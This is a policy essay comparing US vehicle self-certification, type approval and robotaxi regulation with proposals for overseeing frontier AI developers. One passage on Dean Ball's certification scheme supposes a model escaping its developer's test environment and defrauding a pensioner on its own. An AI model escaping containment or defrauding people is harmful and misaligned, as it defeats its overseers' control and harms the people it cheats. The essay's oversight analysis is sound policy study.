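# Manufacturer self-certification of automated vehicles and its lessons for frontier AI oversight

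## Certification, approval and attestation: the terms of the comparison

Under self-certification, the maker of a product declares that it meets the legal safety standards and sells it without prior approval from any authority. The United States has regulated cars this way since the late 1960s. Europe and much of the rest of the world use type approval, in which a government authority examines and approves a vehicle design before the vehicle goes on sale. For decades the difference interested mainly carmakers and trade negotiators, but it matters to more people now that software drives some of the cars. Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless taxis, provides over 400,000 trips a week, according to Walker Smith and Wansley's *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026). The developers of the most capable AI models are in a somewhat similar position to US carmakers, since they do much of the safety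 testing of their own products and publish their own accounts of it, although carmakers certify against a detailed written standard.

### Five ways to seek assurance about a brake

A state that wants assurance about a dangerous product can accept the maker's declaration, approve the product itself, require a permit to operate it, require an audit by an outside body, or correct faults after they cause harm. Most regimes combine these. The burden each option places on the maker and the state is easiest to see with a simple product, such as a brake.

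Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) No. 135 covers the brakes of cars and light trucks in the United States. Its central test takes a few lines to describe. The car travels at 100 km/h on a dry, nearly level track, with its brakes no hotter than 100 °C. The driver presses the pedal with a force of at most 500 newtons, and the car must stop within 70 metres without any wheel locking for more than a tenth of a second at speeds above 15 km/h. The driver gets six attempts, and under eCFR's *Standard No. 135; Light vehicle brake systems*, the online text of the regulation, one stop within the distance is enough. For cars too slow to reach 100 km/h the limit is S ≤ 0.10V + 0.0060V², where S is the distance in metres and V the speed in km/h. (At V = 100 the formula gives the same 70 metres.)

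Under self-certification, the maker decides how to check that its cars would pass. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which writes and enforces the FMVSS, encourages makers to run the specified tests. But its *Recommended Best Practices for Importers of Motor Vehicles and Motor Vehicle Equipment* explains that the law requires "reasonable care" in certifying. Makers do not send in their test data either. When a company that planned to make seat frames asked who should apply for approval and testing, NHTSA replied that nobody had to, and advised makers to keep their test data as evidence of due care.

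The state writes the standard and then tests samples, which NHTSA's compliance office has done since 1968. Writing the standard is hard. By statute, every FMVSS must be objective and practicable so that a manufacturer can certify each vehicle against it, according to the rule that created the brake standard (Federal Register, 1995). Manufacturers can therefore self-certify to a federal standard only where someone has written a pass-or-fail test.

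Under type approval, an outside body checks the vehicle before it goes on sale. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 13-H* (2023), the international braking rule for passenger cars, requires the manufacturer to submit a description of the vehicle type, a list of the brake components and detailed drawings of each. The manufacturer also provides a representative car to the technical service that conducts the approval tests. If the car passes, the approval authority grants an approval number, which every car of that type carries. The manufacturer must notify the authority of any later change to the vehicle type or its brakes. The authority normally inspects the controls at each factory every two years, and it can withdraw the approval if production drifts from the approved type. On some points, such as when automatic braking must light the stop lamps, the authority accepts the manufacturer's own confirmation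 of compliance.

The American Automotive Policy Council, a lobby for US carmakers, describes the US system as "trust-but verify" and type approval as "verify-but-trust". The description favours the US system, but it fits brakes fairly well, because NHTSA wrote the 1995 standard to harmonise with its European counterpart. The two systems differ more in who checks the brakes, and when, than in what the brakes must do. Walker Smith and Wansley say the differences are real but often overstated.

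A permit to operate covers a company and its activity, whereas type approval covers a design. A state that issues permits for driverless cars does not usually retest their brakes. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (Ahsan, Al Hasan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Texas, for example, asks an applicant for evidence of compliance with the FMVSS, along with insurance, a recording device and information for emergency services, and can suspend the authorisation if the operation endangers the public. Any weakness in the manufacturer's certificate therefore carries over to the permit, but the permit also gives the state a quick way to stop the operator.

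US brake law requires no independent audit. If it did, the manufacturer would have to let a body it did not control examine its test records, and perhaps a car. The government would have to settle who qualifies as an auditor, what the auditor may see and who reads the report. A technical service does similar work, but an authority uses its findings directly to decide whether to grant approval. An audit alone involves no such decision, so someone else must have the power to act on its findings.

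Correction after harm means investigations and recalls. A brake hose may pass every test when new and crack after three winters, a defect that no standard may cover. The state first has to notice the pattern, often from crashes, and the maker then has to notify owners and repair the cars.

### Levels of automation and the operational design domain

SAE International, an engineering society, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5 in a standard called J3016. At Level 2, the system steers, brakes and accelerates while a person supervises and remains the driver. Despite its name, Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" is a Level 2 system, and the driver must watch the road the whole time. At Level 3, the system drives, but a person must take over on request. At Level 4, the system drives by itself within set conditions, and if something fails, it must bring the vehicle to a safe state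 without help from a person. Waymo's robotaxis work at this level. A Level 5 system would drive anywhere a human driver could.

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task at Levels 3 to 5. The levels describe how the driving task is divided between person and machine, and the manufacturer decides which division to design for. They do not measure quality, so a Level 2 system is not an ADS, however well it drives.

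Each ADS has an operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which its developer intends it to work. For most American systems that has meant mapped areas of a few warm cities, sometimes with particular roads left out. The domain is part of any safety claim. London and Danks, in *Regulating Autonomous Vehicles* (2018), give the example of a delivery truck that runs between a freight terminal and a few fixed depots. If the same truck were sent to any address in a city, it would meet junctions, detours and pedestrians that nobody considered when testing it on the fixed routes. They argue that regulators should then evaluate it again, although no component has changed.

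### The vehicle and its driver

American law divides road safety between the states, which license drivers, and the federal government, which regulates vehicle design. The general power to protect public safety belongs to the states, and in the early twentieth century they began to register cars and license drivers. The Supreme Court accepted this in *Hendrick v. Maryland* in 1915 because Congress had not legislated. In 1966 Congress took over the regulation of vehicle design. A manufacturer builds one model for the whole country and cannot sensibly build it to fifty brake standards, so the statute bars states from setting a different standard for any aspect of performance that a federal standard covers. Licensing stayed with the states, since drivers live in a state, its police stop them, and its courts can take their licences away.

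An ADS is equipment that a manufacturer installs in a vehicle, but it also does the driving. London and Danks point out that approval of a vehicle and approval of a driver have rested on quite different grounds. A vehicle has to meet performance limits in a well-defined setting. A human driver answers some questions and steers round a simple course, and the examiner assumes that anyone who can do this also has the ordinary abilities that real roads demand. Nobody can make the same assumption about software, because a program might complete the course perfectly and then fail to recognise a police officer directing traffic.

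The brake standard shows the gap between testing a vehicle's equipment and testing how it drives. The standard requires a foot control. In June 2026 NHTSA proposed to drop that requirement for vehicles that no human will ever drive, while keeping the stopping distances. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs* describes the change as ensuring that such a vehicle can physically stop when commanded. The test does not cover whether the software gives the command in time, for example to avoid a child between parked cars. NHTSA says that it is developing separate performance standards for real-world driving, and that in the meantime its powers over defects and recalls apply.

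It is uncertain how much such standards can cover. London and Danks doubted that anyone could write them, because a performance standard needs a known context and an ADS has to identify its own context. NHTSA now says it has begun work on competency standards that can meet the statute's strict test of objectivity. London and Danks's objection is strongest where the operational design domain is wide, because a regulator can list most of what a vehicle will meet on a few fixed routes but not across a whole city in any weather.

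The states have not given up their role either. AAMVA, the association of state and provincial licensing agencies, argues in *Comments on Modernization of FMVSS No 135 To Accommodate ADS Equipped Vehicles* (2026) that anyone who remotely controls an automated vehicle must hold proper driving credentials, wherever that person is. Under a 2019 model state law cited by Walker Smith and Wansley, a qualified company instead declares to the state that it will be the legal driver of certain vehicles. This declaration gives the police and the courts someone to hold responsible, but it does not establish that the company's software drives well.

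### What the developer of a frontier model can attest to

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model has no fixed task, so the same model may write software, answer a question about a drug interaction or operate a computer on a user's behalf. A self-attestation is a developer's formal statement about such a model, and it can be about a test result, a process or a level of risk. Vehicle makers also make all three kinds of claim.

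A test result is a statement such as "this version of the model, without internet access, answered 41 of 100 questions about handling dangerous viruses correctly". An outsider with the same version, questions and settings can repeat the test. The 70-metre stop is a claim of this kind, and for decades anyone with a car, a track and a gauge on the pedal could check it. Checking is harder in a vehicle without a pedal, where the order to brake is a software message on an internal network. Under the 2026 proposal, the manufacturer would specify which message counts as full braking. Ganesh Shete, a compliance specialist, notes in Automotive Testing Technology International that outside laboratories would then need the manufacturer's proprietary list of signals. An outsider testing an AI model similarly depends on the developer for access to the model and an honest account of the settings.

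Test results also go out of date. Developers often fine-tune a trained model, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, point out that this changes the model's internal weights and makes earlier validation obsolete. A good result can also mean less for AI than it does for brakes. A single stop within 70 metres proves that the car can stop in that distance, but a low score on a test of dangerous knowledge may show that the model lacks the knowledge, or only that the testers failed to draw it out.

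A process claim is about what the developer did, such as running certain tests before release or having them reviewed by staff outside the product team who could have delayed the launch. To check it, an outsider needs records, logs and interviews, because rerunning a test would not show what the developer did. Getting these requires access to the company, either with its consent or under legal compulsion. A carmaker makes the same type of claim when it says it met its duty of reasonable care, and it keeps test data in case it has to show this. A process claim can be true even if the product is dangerous, because a developer can follow every step of a poor procedure.

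A claim about the level of risk concerns how likely harm is, for example that a robotaxi is safer than a human driver, or that releasing a model will not appreciably raise the chance of a catastrophic attack. An outsider can examine the argument for such a claim and its assumptions but has no single measurement to repeat. Experience provides useful evidence if the harm is frequent. Waymo's researchers compared 56.7 million miles of driverless travel with human benchmarks and found significantly fewer crashes with injuries. Walker Smith and Wansley accept the direction of that result for routine driving, although the data are self-reported and the benchmarks are open to dispute.

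Waymo had driven only about 200 million miles by February 2026, too few for a reliable comparison of its fatal collision rate with the American average. By one estimate, that average is about 1.33 fatal collisions per 100 million miles, so a fleet with the same rate would have two or three over Waymo's distance on average. If the collisions are independent, about one such fleet in four would have one or none by luck. London and Danks add that a mileage total is not very informative without an account of where the vehicle drove. For an AI model that people use for almost anything, there is no agreed equivalent of the mile with which to estimate the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened.

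The question is how far a state can rely on a manufacturer's own claims about a product whose behaviour depends on software, and what checks and powers it needs to enforce them. States have tried several approaches with automated vehicles, with both successes and failures. Whether any of these can work for frontier AI depends largely on what kind of claim the developer is making and who could find out if it is false.

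## Three positions on who should vouch for safety

In 2016 NHTSA asked the public whether it should have the power to approve automated vehicles before they could be sold. According to Miller, Beales and Perez, the agency took no side in its policy paper. It listed several options, including requiring manufacturers to report their testing and analysis before sale, or testing each vehicle itself and keeping it off the market until it passed. The debate that followed has changed little since, and people now repeat much of it about frontier AI. Some would let the maker certify its product and have the state act afterwards if something is wrong. Others want the state to approve the product before release. A third group would have the maker present its case for safety and an independent body check it.

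### The maker certifies and the state enforces afterwards

R Street Institute's *Self-driving car makers shouldn't have to ask NHTSA 'mother, may I?'* objects to approval mainly because of the delay. It summarizes comments that the free-market think tank and two allies filed on the 2016 policy. They pointed to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves aircraft designs, and warned that approving a car could also take years. Reiferson (2023) reports in *Steering Towards Safety* that, according to NHTSA's own review, the FAA took three to five years on average to certify an aircraft and eight years to certify the Boeing 787. Carmakers bring out new models every year, and developers change driving software far more often. American Action Forum's *Comments for the Record* argues that approval would threaten "permissionless innovation", the freedom to sell something new without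 first persuading an official.

Waiting for a standard can take even longer. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Agile Regulation for Auto Safety and Innovation* (2022) traces the history of the US safety standard for electric vehicles, under which a battery must not leak, break loose or shock rescuers. In 1991, NHTSA first asked what rules might be needed. It proposed a standard in 1998 and issued it in 2010. A developer can change driving software within days of spotting a fault, so a standard that took nineteen years to write would be out of date by the time it was issued.

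The commentary does not conclude that new technology should go unsupervised. It describes a division of labour that Congress set up decades ago. Where a technology is mature, NHTSA writes a standard and the maker certifies against it. Where it is new, NHTSA relies on its power over defects, which covers every part of a car's performance, whether or not a standard mentions it. The agency can use that power before anyone gets hurt. Electronic stability control and automatic emergency braking both reached the market long before any rule required them, as Owens (2025), in *Enabling American Innovation Through a National Safety Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, points out. (James Owens was acting head of NHTSA and now works for Nuro, which develops automated driving systems.)

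In one of the commentary's own examples, though, the countries that require prior approval let a new product in first. Europeans have been able to buy cars with cameras in place of side mirrors since 2016, while the US mirror standard still barred such cars in 2022.

Defenders of self-certification also argue that the maker knows more than any official. Templeton, in *Regulating Robocar Safety*, says that even the developers had not settled how to prove their cars safe, so regulators could hardly tell them. His example is Google's early years, when companies running important internet services usually bought expensive, reliable computers. Google bought cheap ones, expected them to break and arranged for other machines to take over when they did, and its service became one of the most reliable in the world. A standard written at the time would probably have required the expensive computers.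 Templeton also doubts that an outside body could recertify a driving system each time its developer changes the software. He wrote when Google's cars had driven 700,000 miles, and the industry has since learned a lot about testing, but recertifying every update is still a problem.

A maker that certifies its own vehicles still faces civil penalties if it certifies a non-compliant one without reasonable care, and it pays for any recall. Templeton adds that a false certificate weakens the maker's position in court, because it must answer for the lie as well as the harm. Fodouop (2023), in *The Road to Optimal Safety*, is less confident about the courts. He found only a handful of lawsuits over crashes involving automated driving, and they had been settled, dismissed on technical grounds, or were still pending. A settlement compensates the victim's family, but it usually leaves no public finding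 on how the software failed, so other developers learn little.

People who hold this position argue hardest that delaying driverless cars leads to deaths. In R Street Institute's *Regulators are eager for driverless cars—and I might lose a bet*, the policy analyst Caleb Watney says that each day without them potentially means another 90 to 100 deaths. That is close to the total number of people killed on US roads each day, so the figure would be right only if driverless cars prevented nearly all road deaths. People who make this argument often cite a NHTSA statistic as showing that driver error causes 94 percent of crashes. The engineer Missy Cummings, who joined NHTSA as senior safety adviser in 2021, disputes that reading in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*. NHTSA had described the driver's error as the last event in a chain that could also include bad lighting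 or poor road design, and had said not to interpret it as the cause of the crash.

According to Reiferson, Watney and Adam Thierer, another policy analyst, also projected that slowing the spread of automated vehicles by 5 percent would lead to 15,500 more deaths over 31 years, and that a 25 percent delay would lead to 112,400 over 40 years. Spread evenly, that comes to 500 and about 2,800 deaths a year, in a country where some 40,000 people die on the roads annually. These numbers are large, but much smaller than one would expect from Watney's daily figure. The projections also depend on the vehicles being much safer than human drivers when they arrive. Reiferson notes that the model does not seem to allow for customers losing confidence after a bad crash, which would also slow adoption.

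Thierer and the law scholar Kevin Frazier have since applied the argument to AI in the R Street Institute's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI*. In 2017 Congress considered two bills to create a federal framework for automated vehicles and override some state rules. Opponents warned that the public would become crash test dummies, and both bills failed. More than 278,000 people died on US roads from 2018 to 2024. Frazier and Thierer believe an earlier start on automated vehicles would have saved many of them, though they do not blame the bills' opponents for all of the deaths. They use the term "invisible graveyard" for people who die because a safer technology comes late.

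They see the same mistake in the more than 1,500 AI proposals then pending across the country. They say that many of these forbid things that are already illegal, and that most assume the world is safe enough without the new technology. They want Congress to stop states from regulating how companies train, evaluate and launch leading models, and evidence of actual results to guide the rules.

Frazier and Thierer fairly point out that delay has victims, who are harder to see than the victims of a crash. But with cars, somebody counts the deaths on both sides, and no one has a similar count for general-purpose AI. Their essay also adopts only half of the vehicle system. American carmakers may sell without permission because NHTSA can investigate any defect afterwards and make them fix it, but the essay proposes no agency with that power over AI models.

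### The state approves before release

In March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Arizona. Uber was testing there partly because Arizona's rules were looser than California's. Those who favour approval cite her death to argue that, under after-the-fact enforcement, the state acts only once someone has been harmed, and that person may never have agreed to take part in the test.

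In *When Rubber Meets the Road*, Mathews (2020) proposes type approval modeled on the FAA's, in which the regulator follows a design through development and approves it before sale. According to Reiferson, Mathews would limit approval to the automated driving system and the hardware it depends on, and let the maker certify the rest of the car. Mathews also expects approval to help the industry by making people more willing to ride in driverless cars. In a 2017 Pew Research Center survey, 56 percent of American adults said they would not ride in one. Reiferson answers that the driving system is the most complex part of the car and changes fastest, so limiting approval to it would save little time. He would keep self-certification but have makers report their tests to NHTSA before sale, which he thinks the agency could require without a new law.

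The Regulatory Review's *Designing a Regulatory Check on Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) reports that the legal scholar Amin Yacoub wants Congress to let NHTSA review all new vehicle technology before the public can buy it, as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews drugs. Yacoub does not accept that approval must always be slow, because the FDA can authorise a product quickly in an emergency, as it did with a Covid-19 vaccine. He adds that manufacturers also lose sales and loyal customers when a recall comes after release. He argues that nobody knows how large the risk from a new driving system is, and that this is a reason to review it before release. This is his reply to the possible objection that such a system is less certain to affect public safety than a faulty drug.

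Approval before sale would not have covered the car that killed Herzberg, however, because Uber was still testing it. To address that risk, the state has to control testing as well. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, asked in its *AV 3.0 Comment* (2018) for a ban on testing on public roads and for compulsory safety reports in place of voluntary ones. Developers learn about rare situations mainly by meeting them on the road, so a complete ban would have slowed their progress. Most proposals would instead require permits or some kind of examination.

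Henry Liu, who directs the University of Michigan's test centre for automated vehicles, suggests requiring the vehicles to pass a driving test (Krisher, 2024, *Self-driving cars should be required to pass a driver’s test like humans*). The federal government would set a minimum standard, and a vehicle would have to meet it in the kind of traffic where its maker wanted to use it. The test would include turning left across oncoming traffic without a green arrow, stopping at a stop sign, and noticing and giving way to a small pedestrian crossing the road. Liu thinks a company ready to deploy at scale would pass easily and would then meet less resistance from cities.

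A test like this is quick and would catch an incompetent system before it reached the public, though Liu accepts that it could not prevent every crash. London and Danks's point that a simple course reveals less about software than about a person also applies here. Developers would also train for the test if they knew what was in it. A pass would therefore rule out the worst systems but reveal little about the others.

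Cummings is more worried about incentives. Errors in driving software stay hidden until a particular situation triggers them, so finding them takes long and expensive testing, mostly on real roads. A company racing to market gains by ending tests early, and she expects companies to cut corners unless a government prevents it. In March 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, drove into the back of an articulated bus. Its software had estimated the position of the bus's rear from the dimensions of an ordinary bus and disregarded the laser sensor, which had measured it correctly. Experts had thought such a crash almost impossible for a car with that equipment. Cummings also warns that a system can get worse without anyone changing it, for example when a fleet moves to a city with different buses.

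She applies this lesson to AI in general, arguing that companies should not police themselves and that agencies should set limits on where and how a system may operate and issue permits accordingly. She opposes a ban or even a pause. Her main concern is that the agencies do not have enough people who understand the technology. This is a problem for her proposal, because officials who cannot judge the evidence will end up relying on the company's account of it. She suggests better pay, scholarships and placing government staff in university laboratories, all of which take years.

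The case for licensing frontier AI goes further than the case for cars, because a model can be harder to correct after release. In 2023, Markus Anderljung and colleagues made this case in *Frontier AI Regulation*, giving three reasons to act early. A model can have dangerous abilities that its developer did not expect, nobody can reliably prevent misuse once it is in use, and its abilities spread because others copy the methods or obtain the model itself. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can keep a copy, and the developer cannot recall it.

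They proposed that governments develop safety standards, require developers to register and report what they are building, and find a way to enforce the standards, with licensing as one option. Before deploying a model, a developer would assess its risks, let outsiders examine it, and use the results to decide whether to go ahead. The developer would also monitor the model after deployment. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a similar plan the same year, in which an independent oversight body would license developers of advanced general-purpose models and could audit applicants. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would instead give the federal government power to block particular models.

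Anderljung and colleagues mostly ask developers to follow a process. A licensing authority could confirm that a risk assessment took place, but it would have to judge for itself whether the assessment was good and the remaining risk acceptable. Officials don't have to make that judgement with the braking test. A licence for frontier AI would therefore depend much more on the skill of the people who grant it and on what the developer lets them see.

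### The maker attests and an independent body verifies

Axios' *The case for certifying AVs before they take to the road* (2019) noted that manufacturers had no performance standard for certifying how an automated vehicle drives. It suggested that, until one existed, an outside body could review each system using agreed safety criteria, simulations and road tests. The system would have to pass each stage before moving to the next, as trainee pilots do. Outside review appeals to people who think officials cannot keep up with the technology but do not want to rely on the manufacturer's word that a vehicle is safe.

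Philip Koopman, a longtime Carnegie Mellon University engineer, has argued for this more persistently than almost anyone. The federal standards do not test how software drives, and Koopman does not think adding more tests would solve the problem. In his view, safe software comes from disciplined engineering, and tests check that the discipline worked. Aviation, railways and the chemical industry follow their own published safety standards. Koopman finds that carmakers mostly do not claim to follow theirs, although their own engineers helped write them. He also argues that rules need not hold back invention. Requiring test drivers to be properly trained, for instance, does not limit the software they supervise.

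Koopman led the drafting of UL 4600, a standard for automated vehicles that the American standards body UL published in 2020. It calls for the developer to produce a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular place. The developer starts with a broad claim, for example that a robotaxi is safe enough to carry passengers in central Phoenix by day and night. The developer then breaks this into smaller claims, such as that the car detects pedestrians in time to stop, and supports each with evidence like sensor tests, simulations, braking distances and records from the road. The developer must also state its assumptions. A reviewer can then ask whether the night tests included people in dark clothes or wheelchairs, and what the car does if a sensor fails halfway across a junction.

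UL 4600 contains long lists of hazards and common mistakes, and the developer must deal with each one or explain why it does not apply. It sets no pass mark for driving and does not tell developers which sensors to use. Developers must also update the safety case with experience. If the case assumes that pedestrians rarely step out from between parked cars, but the fleet encounters this every day, the developer has to revise the argument and perhaps the car. Ongoing revision suits frequently changing software better than a single approval does, though somebody must still review the revisions.

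UL 4600 also requires an assessment by someone independent of the people who built the system. The assessor may work for the same company, as long as the independence is real, so following the standard does not guarantee an outside audit. Assessors see mainly the evidence that the developer has collected, and a well-written argument can hide a missing test. Two competent assessors might also disagree about whether the remaining risk is acceptable, whereas they would rarely disagree about a measured stopping distance.

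The most detailed plan of this type for frontier AI is Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Ball rejects a single government regulator for several reasons. AI will compete with lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies, and each group could lobby that regulator for rules that slow AI down, such as a requirement that a licensed professional review its output. Companies know more than their regulator and tend to shape its rules. Congress may also underfund the regulator. Ball's example is the bureau that enforces US export controls on AI chips, which has had too little money and outdated computers even though both parties support its work.

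His scheme would work as follows:

1. A legislature creates a commission that licenses private certifiers. An applicant has to show technical and legal competence and independence from the industry.
2. Each certifier publishes its own standards for safety and security. Ball wants several of them, competing for developers.
3. A developer may choose a certifier or stay out of the scheme altogether.
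4. The certifier checks that the developer meets its standards, and audits it once a year.
5. A certified developer gets protection from tort claims, which are lawsuits for compensation, over harm that other people cause by misusing its models.
6. The certifier can withdraw this protection if the developer breaks the standards. A developer that has been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent cannot rely on it in any case.
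7. The commission audits the certifiers, renews their licences periodically and can revoke the licence of one that has been negligent.

If a criminal used a certified model to cheat a pensioner out of her savings, she could sue the criminal but not the developer. This protection from lawsuits would not apply if the model escaped from the developer's test environment and cheated her by itself. It also would not affect consumer protection or civil rights laws. The certificate covers the company and its practices as a whole, because developers update models almost weekly and a certificate for one version would soon be out of date.

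Ball defends the exchange by comparing AI with the telephone and electricity. A victim of telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company, and he thinks a general-purpose model can be used and misused in even more ways than a phone line. If courts held a developer responsible for every foreseeable misuse of intelligence, its responsibility would have almost no limit. He also fears that one judge or jury with no knowledge of AI could set the rules for the whole industry. The comparison is imperfect because a phone company does not design what its callers say, whereas an AI developer decides in training which requests its model will refuse.

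Developers may look for the most lenient certifier. Ball would discourage this by making all of a certifier's clients share the consequences of its failures. Suppose companies A and B both choose a lax certifier, and a badly supervised model from B causes serious harm. The commission can then revoke the certifier's licence, and A loses its protection along with B. A therefore has a reason to avoid the lax certifier. To keep certifiers independent, Ball suggests that staff might have to sell their shares in AI companies, that people who recently worked in the industry might be kept off a certifier's board, and that the law might cap the proportion of its staff they make up.

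Ball calls collective revocation a blunt instrument, intended for serious misconduct. It might be too blunt to use if most of the large developers had chosen the same certifier. The commission would have to strip protection from companies that had done nothing wrong, and those companies would lobby hard against it. Developers would know this in advance, which weakens the threat. The deterrent works better with many certifiers of similar size, but there are only a few frontier developers to share among them.

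The liability protection gives developers a reason to join, but it also removes a penalty that defenders of self-certification rely on. If a certifier misses something, a victim of misuse may have no claim against the developer unless she can prove gross negligence or something worse. Ball offers weaker versions, in which the protection could stop at some level of damage, such as $500 million, or a court could presume that a certified developer took reasonable care unless the victim proves otherwise. He admits that weaker protection will attract fewer developers. A developer that expects few successful lawsuits has little reason to join even for full protection.

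### The facts in dispute

Much of this disagreement is about values, such as how to weigh a death caused by a new machine against one that an earlier release would have prevented. Fodouop observes that rules can lead to deaths when they are too strict as well as when they are too lax. But the three positions also rest on different factual beliefs, some of which can be tested against how regimes have performed.

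One question is whether a testable standard exists for the behavior that matters to safety. Owens supports self-certification but concedes that no such standard exists for how an ADS drives. He says developers increasingly want performance requirements because designing a vehicle takes three to eight years and they need to know the rules before they invest. He wants NHTSA to build up a set of traffic scenarios that a system must handle, and to let companies share data on unusual situations. Without a testable standard, an approval authority is not much better placed than the manufacturer to judge safety, because neither has anything definite to check against. If Koopman is right that tests cannot establish the safety of software, the safety case would still have to provide most of the assurance, even with a good set of scenarios.

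The positions also differ on whether anyone will notice a failure, which enforcement afterwards depends on. A crash leaves a damaged car and often a police report, and an automated vehicle records far more about the moments before a collision than a human driver could remember. Even so, Fodouop complains that regulators were asking for written descriptions when they could have had the data. With a general-purpose model, the harm may happen far from the developer, and a victim of fraud may never learn that the criminal used AI, let alone which model.

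Correcting a fault also takes time. The GW commentary relies on software updates that arrive within days, and Fodouop would have NHTSA reconstruct each crash in simulation and tighten its standards in response. Both assume harm comes slowly enough for somebody to learn from the early cases. Ball imagines AI agents that commit 10,000 successful frauds in a day, while the police investigate them one by one. A developer can change or withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but not weights it has already published.

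Prior approval may not catch more problems than self-certification. That depends on what the authority examines and how much it has to rely on the manufacturer. Mathews takes the FAA as his model, but Fodouop notes that aviation specialists have called it a "tombstone agency", one that acts only after people die. The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX after leaving part of the work to Boeing's own employees, and two crashes then killed 346 people. The Cruise robotaxi that later hit an articulated bus might well have passed Liu's driving test, since a basic test would probably not include such a bus.

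People disagree about whether experience with self-driving cars applies to AI. Cummings thinks it does, because both kinds of system make statistical guesses and fail in ways that are hard to predict. Frazier and Thierer agree that it applies but draw the opposite lesson. Ball leaves self-driving cars out of his proposal because he tentatively thinks that existing law suits them reasonably well and that software anyone can copy without limit needs something different.

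## What a US maker's certificate covers, and two robotaxis that tested it

When a US carmaker certifies a vehicle, it states that the vehicle complies with the federal standards that apply to it, not that the vehicle is safe. The difference is modest for an ordinary car, because the standards cover much of the machine and a licensed person does the driving, but it is large for a driverless car. Zoox and Tesla have certified robotaxis with no steering wheel or pedals, and both cases raise the question of who decides which standards apply.

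### From the standard to the label

The duty to certify comes from two sections of the federal vehicle safety statute, which NHTSA (2020) explained in a notice about its test procedures. Section 30112 of title 49 of the US Code prohibits anyone from selling a vehicle, importing it or otherwise putting it into interstate commerce unless it has a certificate and complies with every applicable FMVSS in force on its date of manufacture. Under section 30115, a maker may not issue a certificate if, using reasonable care, it has reason to know that the certificate is false or misleading on a material point.

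A maker's duty to build cars that comply is separate from its duty to take reasonable care when certifying them. Suppose a maker tests its seat-belt anchors properly, certifies the car and later learns that a supplier sent a batch of weak bolts. The maker took reasonable care over the certificate, but cars with those bolts do not comply, so it has to recall them.

More than 60 FMVSS are in force, and the statute requires them to be objective. In a 1972 case between Chrysler and the Department of Transportation, a federal appeals court explained that this meant relying on readings from measuring instruments rather than people's opinions. FMVSS No. 208, which covers occupant protection in a crash, is an example. NHTSA crashes a car at up to 35 mph with a belted dummy inside. Instruments record several measurements, including how far the dummy's chest compresses, and the standard sets a limit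 on that compression.

Instead of running this test, the maker can rely on a different test, a computer simulation, or an engineering analysis. Reasonable care depends partly on the maker's resources, so NHTSA may expect less of a small company than of a large one. This makes sense for a workshop that builds a few trailers a month, but a small company with an entirely new kind of vehicle may need testing the most.

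Once satisfied, the maker takes responsibility for compliance with all the applicable standards by fixing a label to the vehicle. On separately sold equipment, the letters "DOT" usually serve the same purpose.

NHTSA usually checks compliance by buying new vehicles that already carry the label and testing them. The maker doesn't know which car NHTSA will buy, so it can't specially prepare one, as it could under the European procedure, where the manufacturer supplies a representative car. But NHTSA can't buy a robotaxi from a company that keeps its whole fleet, so it has to ask for information or visit.

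### The 2020 notice on test procedures

NHTSA cannot run some of its tests on a car without manual controls. FMVSS No. 126, on electronic stability control, calls for a machine to turn the steering wheel through a precise swerve. In 2016, when Google asked about a planned car with no steering wheel or brake pedal, NHTSA replied that a maker could not validly certify a vehicle unless NHTSA had a way to verify its compliance. A company with such a design would therefore have to apply for an exemption or wait for NHTSA to write new tests.

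Some companies went on certifying vehicles that NHTSA could not test exactly as the test procedures were written, while others felt unable to. Nuro, which was developing a small delivery vehicle with no room for people, asked for an exemption from parts of the rear-visibility test and from other rules.

In December 2020 NHTSA withdrew this part of its answer to Google. It concluded that the test procedures describe how NHTSA itself will test and do not bind the maker. A maker that acts in good faith and with reasonable care may certify a vehicle even if the vehicle's design makes the official procedure impossible. NHTSA presented this as a return to the position it had held since the early 1970s.

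The change is easy to defend, since tests are meant to measure cars, and it would be odd to require a steering wheel in every car just because a test uses a steering machine. But it also made some certificates harder to contradict. The result of NHTSA's own procedure decides whether a vehicle complies. If the agency can't run that procedure, it has to examine whatever the maker did instead and argue about whether that was good enough.

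NHTSA did not relax the requirements themselves. Some standards require particular equipment as well as a level of performance, and a footnote to the notice gives a sun visor and a brake pedal as examples. The notice therefore lets a maker find another way to show that a car without a brake pedal stops within 70 metres, but does not exempt the car from the requirement to have a pedal.

### A certificate that leaves out the driving

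The FMVSS specify equipment, such as lamps and mirrors, and the performance of brakes, glass, restraints and other vehicle parts. None of them tests how software drives. In another notice, an early request for comments on a safety framework for automated driving, NHTSA (2020) acknowledged that its rulemaking on automated vehicles had focused more on their design than on the performance of the driving system.

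Suppose a company builds a normal car with a steering wheel, pedals and mirrors, and adds sensors and software that can drive it with nobody inside. The company can certify the car like any other as long as the additions do not interfere with anything a standard covers. It has to know how a crash-test dummy's chest fares in a crash, but it does not have to show that the software would notice a cyclist and avoid a crash.

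Several fleets on the road have this legal status. Zoox's vehicles lack steering wheels and pedals, so they need a federal approval that Waymo's current fleet does not, according to TTNews' *Amazon’s Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis*. Tesla's older robotaxis, which run in parts of Texas and Florida, are Model Y cars with the controls the rules require, according to Outlook Business' *US regulator NHTSA has opened an investigation*. NHTSA can use its power over defects if these cars drive badly, but nobody has had to certify beforehand that they drive well.

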